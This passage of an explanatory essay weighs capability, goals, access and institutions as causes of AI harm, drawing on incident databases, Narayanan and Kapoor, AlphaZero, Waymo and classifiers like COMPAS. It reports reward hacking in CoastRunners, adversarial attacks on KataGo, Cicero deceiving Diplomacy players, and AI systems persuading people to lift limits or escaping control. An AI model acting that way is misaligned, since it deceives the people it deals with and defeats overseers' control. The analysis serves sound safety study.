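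Recommending AI as something to study or invest in is very different from proposing to take over a task, and these models may recommend it only because they learned from text that is enthusiastic about AI. A closer test would be to ask weaker models, stronger models and human advisers for plans, and compare how often those plans give an AI continuing control.

### Why conversation takes general ability

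Senior figures in AI have proposed using a very persuasive AI to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development, since it would only ever need to talk. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in response that "just talking" is not a narrow task.

To persuade someone who is on their guard, an AI has to predict how that person would react to many possible statements and choose the few that serve its goal. It can do this only if it can think at least the thoughts that people can. Developers train such a system rather than design each of its parts, so they can't limit an ability to conversation. According to the website, expecting otherwise is like training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess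 computer, didn't need such broad abilities, and its victories in the 1990s didn't lead people to expect an economic upheaval the way ChatGPT did.

If conversation requires general ability, a model trained mainly on text should do useful work soon after someone connects it to other software, whereas a chess program could do nothing useful with an email account. Today's agents support this, since they are mostly language models with tools. But the argument also requires the AI to have goals that conflict with its operators' wishes, and to be capable enough to see that escaping their control would serve those goals. An ordinary chatbot's fluency doesn't establish either.

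The website also discusses an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. Its main objection is that nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop other developers from building a dangerous AI. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and anyone who could express it as one would already know most of what they needed. This objection is about the system's usefulness, so it leaves open that a very narrow, reliably checked output could make even a capable system fairly safe, although a proof could still do harm if it showed how to break a widely used cipher.

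### Intelligence and access

A system that can work out how to do something may still lack the means to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. Resources include money, computing power and help from people. Authority is permission to make decisions for someone else. When a system is allowed to carry out an action that it could previously only recommend, people lose a chance to review it first. Coordination lets several systems or organisations achieve together what none could alone.

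Sienicki and Sienicki also recognise that a system's formal permissions are a poor guide to what it can bring about. It may have technical access beyond its authority, or influence over someone who has the authority it lacks. Operators may also widen its role over time, so the restrictions in force at deployment may not last.

The protection that limited access gives depends on whether access stays limited as systems improve. If operators set limits and enforce them, a very capable system may remain unable to do much harm. But access will grow with capability if people give better systems more of it because they are faster or more trusted, or if those systems become able to persuade people to lift the limits or to hack past them. To see whether they are loosening the limits themselves, organisations could compare the permissions they give successive models for the same job and check whether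 they restore the old limits after something goes wrong.

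## The case that use and institutions decide the harm

Organisations choose what access an AI system gets, what its output triggers and who can overrule it. Some researchers think these choices explain most of the harm that AI causes. A risk score, for example, has no effect until a court or a clinic tells its staff to act on it. If these researchers are right, we can't judge a system's danger from its output or intelligence alone. We also need to know who uses it, for what purpose, and who would notice a mistake.

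Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that machines lack the forethought and intention that agency requires, so agency belongs to the people who design, control and use them. This is mostly a point about definitions, since software without intentions can still do things nobody wanted, and records of actual harm are better evidence of what causes it.

### Six ways AI has caused harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses that then had more than 1,200 entries. CSET had already examined more than 200 incidents by tracing the "chain of harm", the events between a system's deployment and the harm. Harm counted as AI harm only if it followed directly from the system's behaviour. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms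 from patterns that recurred in these chains. CSET hadn't picked the incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so she then sorted a random sample of 200 to check that the six categories still fitted.

Three mechanisms involve someone who intends harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people. In misuse, the user intends the harm. For example, groups of TikTok users reported posts by minority creators en masse because enough reports could trigger automatic removal. In attacks, someone interferes with the system itself. Most attacks in the database took place in experiments, and most of the real ones got round a chatbot's safeguards. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also found relatively few documented attacks on working AI systems,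 and noted that criminals prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.

The other three mechanisms are unintentional. AI failures are errors, malfunctions and bias, as in the COMPAS risk scores that American judges used and the formula that cut home care in Arkansas. Failures of human oversight occur when the person who should catch a mistake doesn't, as when reviewers accepted software findings of cheating in an English test and Britain cancelled thousands of visas. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended in a setting it doesn't suit, as when Amazon's search ranking promoted vaccine misinformation.

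One of Hoffmann's oversight cases shows how much institutions can increase a system's influence. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear prosecution or the loss of their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medication.

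Integration harm can occur even when nobody makes an obvious error. Starbucks used software to match staff to expected customers, which saved money but gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. In Chicago, a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter led to about 70 police dispatches a day. Officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. A more intelligent detector might not have helped, because the city would still have had to decide which calls should wait.

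In Hoffmann's random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved AI failures, far more than any other mechanism. Given the size of the sample, the share in the whole database was probably between 38% and 51%. Another 48 incidents could have been either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders couldn't tell which model someone had used. The categories overlap, so the counts don't add up to 200. Hoffmann found that most incidents were unintentional, although she assumed that harm was unintentional when the evidence was unclear.

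### Does capability matter less than use?

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of her cases involve single-purpose systems, so she objects to policies that use computing power to decide which systems need attention. She thinks the context and governance of a system's design, testing and deployment matter more.

But she didn't measure capability or calculate a correlation. Her cases support the weaker claim that a system doesn't have to be powerful to do serious harm. To calculate a correlation, she would also need data on systems that caused no harm, and the database contains only incidents. Suppose 5% of simple systems and 50% of advanced ones cause an incident, but there are 100 times as many simple systems. The database would contain ten times as many incidents from simple systems, even though each advanced system was ten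 times as likely to cause one.

A weak correlation could also result from two strong effects that offset each other. Many of the 89 failures involved systems that couldn't do their job reliably, and better systems might have made fewer mistakes. But Hoffmann notes that general-purpose models are especially easy to misuse because they do many tasks well. If greater capability both prevents errors and makes misuse easier, it could matter a great deal and still correlate only weakly with the total number of incidents.

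### Incident counts in 2026

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, counted 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database on 17 June 2026 and 2,249 in AIAAIC, a similar collection. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September. These totals can't be compared directly, because the OECD monitor draws on news reports and includes events that could have caused harm. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from under 100 a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures quoted by the website Globaia.

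No count covers all of 2026 by type of system. The nearest thing is a breakdown by theme of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, compiled:

| Theme | New entries | Examples of systems involved |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Video, image and voice generators |
| Political influence | 25 | Video and image generators, chatbots |
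| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 | Language models |
| Physical safety | 18 | Driverless cars, delivery robots |
| Sexual images | 12 | Image generators |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | Image and voice generators |
| Self-harm, violence and dangerous advice | 11 | Chatbots |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Language models, some with tools |
| Public bodies and institutional decisions | 8 | Facial recognition, automated moderation |
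| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Applicant scoring, price-setting software |

Four of these themes are mostly about fabricated media, and together they account for 76 entries, just over half the total. Earlier data look similar. TechRound, whose count for 2025 is slightly lower, reports that 179 of 346 incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

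It isn't clear whether this supports Hoffmann, because a video generator does only one task but can depict almost anything. She points out that image generators have existed since about 2017, while incidents surged only after "nudify" apps became widely available. That suggests availability matters more than capability, but the generators also became much more convincing over the same period, and the incident counts can't separate the two effects.

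The entries also depend heavily on where people look. Atherton warns that his themes don't measure how often harm occurs. Of the 25 entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports of fabricated media around an election there and worked back through the local news. At least six of the entries on physical safety involve Waymo's driverless cars, and at least two involve Zoox's. Waymo has far more cars on the road, so the counts don't show that a Waymo is three times as dangerous.

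Hoffmann acknowledges that journalists prefer striking stories, so the database probably has too few cases of integration harm. It also misses harms that don't happen as separate events, such as students learning less because they rely on AI. The balance between deliberate and accidental harm is uncertain too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* uses a language model to classify the same database, and it classifies about half of all incidents as intentional harm. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that this share has grown every year since 2021, so estimates of it may depend on the date of the sample.

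Some collections also leave out whole types of system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, and in 380 of them an AI agent itself acted. But its rules exclude classifiers that decide eligibility, so its records can't show whether agents cause more harm than classifiers do.

Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from the two databases, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They identified 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred both when a user took part in each step and when the system worked largely alone. But when systems had more autonomy, some failures harmed people who had never used the systems, and some were impossible to undo. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and reverse depends on the system's setup as well as on the model. This supports Hoffmann's emphasis on deployment, but also the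 view that limits on a system's actions affect the severity of harm, because whoever sets up the system chooses those limits.

### Where control over AI lies

Even perfect counts would describe only the systems people have used so far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect institutions to remain important when AI is far more capable. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the scenario they discuss, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power.

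They look for methods of control between trusting the model's own judgement and having a person approve every action. Like Gwern, they expect people who must approve everything to start approving without checking, or to lose out to competitors with fewer checks. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other fields, such as audits, real-time monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each program only the access it needs. Several of these limit a system's actions, so their view overlaps with Karnofsky's, but they also explain why organisations would keep the limits in place.

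A system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They recognise that a system might behave well only until it gained power, but they consider this an engineering problem, partly because better AI also helps people detect deception. Their reply works only if detection keeps up with deception, and anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could make plans people can't check has reason to doubt that it will.

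Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outcome of competition depends on the industry. The driverless-car company Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies faced less pressure to be careful, because social harms are hard to trace to a recommender and regulators acted slowly. These examples suggest that institutions restrain companies best when people can quickly see which product caused the harm, and protect less well against harms that build up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

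Deliberate misuse is harder for this argument to address. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the proposed defences are mainly outside the model, such as email filters and safer browsers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, concedes that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. It still favours strengthening hospitals, schools and power grids over restricting which models companies release, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. It also acknowledges that the American government is bad at the coordinated work needed to strengthen them.

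Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed their argument. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). This is a large exception, since many people who emphasise capability expect such a discontinuity.

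### What incident data would have to show

We can't infer from past incidents how bad the worst harm from an advanced system could be. Suppose simple systems cause 1,000 incidents a year that harm ten people each, or 10,000 people in total. Suppose advanced systems have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that harms a million people, which averages 20,000 people a year. The advanced systems would do twice as much harm on average, but there would be a 55% chance that 30 years of records contained no such accident.

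Incident data would have to compare similar models doing similar work to count against the view that limits on actions decide the harm. Limits would seem to matter little if, for the same amount of use, models that only gave advice caused harm as severe and as hard to undo as models that could act. NarxCare is one case in which advice had a large effect, but one case doesn't establish a rate. The categories in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* distinguish systems that act alone, act under supervision or only make suggestions, but researchers would still need to know how many of each are in use.

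The view that capability and goals matter most would look weaker if, over several generations, stronger models with the same permissions did not cause severe harm or near misses more often than weaker ones. Near misses would have to include attempts to deceive operators or get around restrictions. Someone who expects a capable system to hide its aims could still reply that a clean record proves little, but they would need to explain what evidence could change their mind.

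Little of this evidence exists yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report some kinds of deception by those models even if no one has been harmed. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

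## Does skill in a game carry over into harm outside it?

A game-playing program can be extremely good at reaching a goal while being able to affect almost nothing outside the game. Games therefore help separate the effect of a system's goals and skill from the effect of the actions available to it. AlphaZero, the clearest example, plays far better than any person and is not known to have harmed anyone.

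### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network gives a quick estimate of which moves are promising and who is winning, and its search then tests that estimate. Each simulated continuation follows a path of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates this new position, and the search adds the result to the running average for every move on the path. As Silver and colleagues describe, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions so far. In the usual version of this rule, it picks the move with the highest value of

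Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, p is the network's probability for it, n is how many times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. The network gave an obvious capture a probability of 60%, and 80 tries of it have averaged 0.10. It gave an odd-looking sacrifice only 5%, but four tries have averaged 0.30. The capture now scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and the sacrifice scores 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.40, so the search tries the sacrifice next. If the results stay good, the search keeps trying it, and the program becomes more likely to play it.

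Training pulls the network towards the search's results, so later searches start from better guesses. The program plays both sides, so its opponent improves at the same rate. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

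Few programs are more goal-directed than AlphaZero. It plans ahead and gives up pieces for a later advantage, and all of its training is aimed at the result of the game. Yet it probably comes closest to causing harm when a player secretly uses a program like it to win prize money.

AlphaZero may be harmless because it can only make legal moves, or because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. The restriction to legal moves seems to be enough by itself. A language model that knew a great deal about chemistry and banking, but could only output legal chess moves, could do little more damage than AlphaZero. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because a program that knew nothing about money could still lose a lot of it if someone connected its moves to a bank account.

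Someone who thinks capability matters most can accept all this. AlphaZero can't work out that it is confined, so its good record is not evidence about whether a system that understood its limits would try to get around them.

### Wrong goals and hidden weaknesses

Even in a simple game, rewarding a program for its score can lead to behavior its developers didn't intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the program found a lagoon where it circled and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher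 than human players'.

Engineers often reward intermediate steps because a program learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that each reward equals the change in some measure of progress. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for three more targets each time it circled. If it had instead gained a point for every metre it moved forward along the course and lost a point for every metre it moved back, a circle might have earned 30 points on the way out and lost 30 on the way back, for a net gain of zero.

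A program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is suitable. In another game experiment, researchers wanted a program to collect a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead.

OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. A real speedboat with the same mistaken goal and the same strategy could kill someone, because it would be among real people.

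A program can also have the right goal and still fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs could test how KataGo's network responded to any position, but during games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, then passed too, which ends a game of Go. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a second attacker. This one got KataGo to let it capture a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo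 at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

A human amateur could beat the second attacker at Go, yet human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs. The method creates positions that presumably came up rarely when KataGo played against itself, because a sensible opponent wouldn't create them. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

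Capability alone may not determine how dangerous a system is. KataGo was superhuman on average but very weak in a small set of positions, and an opponent could steer it into them. In Go, the result is a lost game. If a system with the same kind of weakness controlled something valuable, its average performance would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could make it do.

### Adding conversation to a board game

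Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero, the program Meta built to play it, could send messages to the other players, which AlphaZero cannot do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It inferred from the conversation what the other players believed and intended, and wrote messages that served its own plans.

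Meta reports that Cicero got more than double the average human score on a Diplomacy website and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It played 40 games and sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*.

The USC article reports that Cicero "learned to balance deception and honesty", while The Conversation described it as "almost entirely honest" after a close reading of Meta's paper. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but that its plans sometimes changed afterwards. On that account, Cicero could make an honest promise and later betray the player who relied on it.

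Cicero's behavior in at least one game, which Peter Park and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey *AI Deception*, is hard to explain as a later change of plan. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it made England that promise.

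Cicero deceived people without being given a goal of doing so. It was built to do well in a game that often rewards betrayal, and it could use messages to influence what people believed. AlphaZero has a similar goal but can't make promises. This supports the view that a system's goals matter only when its outputs can serve them.

The harm in this case was slight, since Diplomacy players expect to be betrayed and lose only a game. But adding conversation widened the range of possible harm. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) begin the ethical discussion in their *Supplementary Materials* with privacy, because the players' messages that Meta used might contain personal information, which a program that only moves pieces couldn't repeat. The comparison between Cicero and AlphaZero isn't perfectly controlled, because adding conversation also meant adding a language model and a large collection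 of human messages. Cicero's results also don't measure how well chatbots persuade people when more than a game is at stake.

### Learned control of machines

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to control physical machines. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne described a neural network that learned in simulation and then controlled the magnetic coils around the plasma in an experimental fusion device. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, their autonomous racing drone, had beaten three human champions.

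Unlike AlphaZero, these systems can break things, since a bad command could wreck the drone or damage the fusion device. But the drone flies around a known course and the plasma stays inside a vessel, which keeps the range of possible harm small. Engineers can list most of what could go wrong and keep people out of the way.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are narrow systems that operate in uncontrolled environments. Waymo's taxis can do little more than steer, speed up, slow down and signal, but they have to respond to whatever appears on a public road.

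So far, driverless cars seem to injure people much less often than human drivers do. Waymo compares 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with crash records for people driving in the same areas. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82%. The company also reports 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%.

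The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be about 74%, so the finding of a reduction doesn't depend on the adjustment. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) supports the overall finding. The IIHS, an American road-safety institute that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The researchers made their own judgment about which crashes a person would normally have reported, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage. They couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

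Even 271 million miles are too few to judge deaths separately. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 over that distance, and an equally dangerous driverless fleet would have a 7% chance of having none. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles came from versions that differ from the current one (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

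The human comparison also covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure doesn't apply to freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, at least 13 of its cars entered freeway construction zones in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides, changed its software and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

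The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It later issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other hand signals from police. The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on the freeway fix when it announced the recalls on 20 November.

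Waymo says none of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, but they were dangerous because of what could have happened at that speed. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour has nearly eight times the kinetic energy it has at 25, because energy rises with the square of speed. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, but the journalist Andrew Hawkins told KJZZ, a public radio station in Arizona, that even a slight delay matters on a freeway. If an answer took three seconds to arrive, a car going 70 miles an hour would travel about 94 metres in that time.

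The first recall notice gave two possible causes. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a milder version of the CoastRunners problem, in which a program pursues one measure at the expense of what people want. The second would be closer to KataGo's problem, in which a program misjudges an unusual situation. Neither cause requires the car to have a harmful goal, and both would put a construction worker in the same danger.

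### Narrow skill in an open setting

Waymo's narrowness limits the range of harm it can cause. Its cars can hit people, block ambulances or pass a stopped school bus, but they can't defame anyone or write malicious software. Narrowness limits severity much less, since a car can kill someone just by steering and accelerating. The cars also run similar software, so one fault can affect many of them. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure on the same day.

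The freeway incidents also suggest that a system's setting can matter as much as the actions it can take. The cars steer and brake on freeways just as they do in town, but freeways brought higher-speed collisions and different kinds of roadworks. The software changed too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, a safety record from one setting was evidently not enough to show that the cars were ready for another.

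California could act without first finding the fault. It took away Waymo's access to freeways but let it keep offering more than half a million rides a week on other roads. This is a practical reason to limit what a system can do, and to have an institution with the power to impose the limit. Extending the limit to every road might do more harm than good. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes with injuries over the same 271 million miles.

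## How much harm can a label or a score do?

Officials relying on a classifier's output have jailed innocent people, cancelled visas and cut disabled people's care, even though a classifier, unlike a driverless car, only returns a number or a word.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier uses features, which are facts about a case, such as the age of a bank account. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the software multiplies each feature by a weight learned from past cases and adds up the results. It then converts the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose every benefit claim starts at −4, a new bank account adds 2, and a phone number shared with another claimant adds 1.5. A claim with both features has a total of −0.5 and a score of 0.38, which means an estimated 38% chance of fraud.

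Someone also has to choose a threshold. The software labels this claim "high risk" if the threshold is 0.3 and "low risk" if it is 0.5. Finally, an organisation decides what to do when a claim is labelled "high risk". It might ask the claimant for one more document or stop the payment.

### False alarms when fraud is rare

Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 5,000 (0.5%) are committing fraud. Its classifier flags 90% of the fraudsters (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest people (its specificity). It therefore flags 4,500 fraudsters and 49,750 of the 995,000 honest people, so only about 8% of the people it flags are committing fraud.

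In general, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of people screened who are guilty. If it were 20%, about 82% of the people the same classifier flagged would be guilty. A test can therefore work well on a group of suspects but badly on a whole population.

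### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fraudsters through. With some illustrative error rates, the same million people might fare like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fraudsters missed | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 85% | 100 | 149,250 | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 500 | 49,750 | 8% |
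| High | 60% | 99.5% | 2,000 | 4,975 | 38% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high avoids flagging 44,775 honest people but misses 1,500 more fraudsters. That is worth doing if missing a fraudster is less than about 30 times as bad as flagging an honest person. The middle threshold may be reasonable if a flag leads to a phone call, but even the high threshold is hard to defend if a flag leads to an arrest, because 62% of the people arrested would be innocent.

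When the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed case. If a missed fraud costs £570, roughly the average Universal Credit advance, and a false alarm costs £30, a benefits agency should flag anyone whose chance of fraud is above 5%. If a false alarm also cost £570, the threshold should be 50%. An agency that makes the consequences of a label harsher should therefore raise the threshold.

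British police use face-recognition software to search their national database of custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change the following month after forces complained about losing leads.

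Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, so the higher threshold would have cut the number that returned possible matches from about 14,000 to 3,500. We would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct to judge whether this reduction was too large. The police were worse off under the higher threshold, while innocent people who resemble suspects are worse off under the lower one.

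### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people with their arrest records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a flag. Among people whom police did not arrest again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those whom police did arrest again, it had not flagged 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

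In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It preferred to look only at the people COMPAS had flagged. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants, so a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy a judge, but would look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

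Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect classifier can't satisfy both standards when the groups have different base rates. Her proof uses the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the classifier flags, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 60% and FNR 35% for both groups, FPR would have to be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Developers can choose which measures to make equal across the groups, but they can't equalize all three.

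The base rates are open to doubt. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, although it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica also counted new arrests rather than new crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates is due to policing.

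A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, COMPAS was three times as likely to wrongly flag a Black defendant as a white one, compared with about twice as likely at the lower threshold. The British police software showed the opposite effect, so an agency has to measure how a new threshold affects each group.

The harm the scores did is harder to measure. Hoffmann estimates that COMPAS likely contributed to thousands of unjust decisions in Broward County over two years, and mentions a judge who admitted that a score had pushed them towards a harsher sentence. ProPublica's main table includes 1,282 people whom COMPAS flagged and police did not arrest again, but it doesn't show how many of them a judge would have treated more leniently without the score.

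### Cutting care and reclaiming benefits

In Arkansas, a formula directly determined how many hours of home care disabled people received, based on answers to a health questionnaire. Many people lost hours even though their needs hadn't changed. According to Hoffmann, a court case revealed that the formula mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People had complained for some time, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until the lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

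From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare-benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the staff who reviewed high-risk claims got no explanation of the scores. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, which left some families tens of thousands of euros in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

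The model was only part of the cause. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. The harsh repayment rule applied no matter how officials had selected a family. Under a milder rule, the same biased model would still have discriminated but ruined far fewer people.

### The voice check on visa applicants

In 2014, a BBC documentary showed stand-ins taking English tests for people who needed British visas. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that provided the test, used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on recordings under different names. Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of the recordings and that reviewers accepted its results, even though such a high rate was an obvious warning sign.

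The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) instead reports that the software flagged 88% of about 66,000 tests in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners then checked each match, and ETS recorded at least some doubt about 42% of them. The 97% figure is the share of British tests that ETS finally classified as "invalid" or "questionable".

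On these figures, the listeners often overruled the software, but this seldom led ETS to clear anyone. ETS also considered how many suspicious results each test centre had. It classified 33,663 British tests as invalid and 22,476 as questionable, and cleared only 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results if it could identify them, and told people with questionable results to take another test if they wanted to extend their visas.

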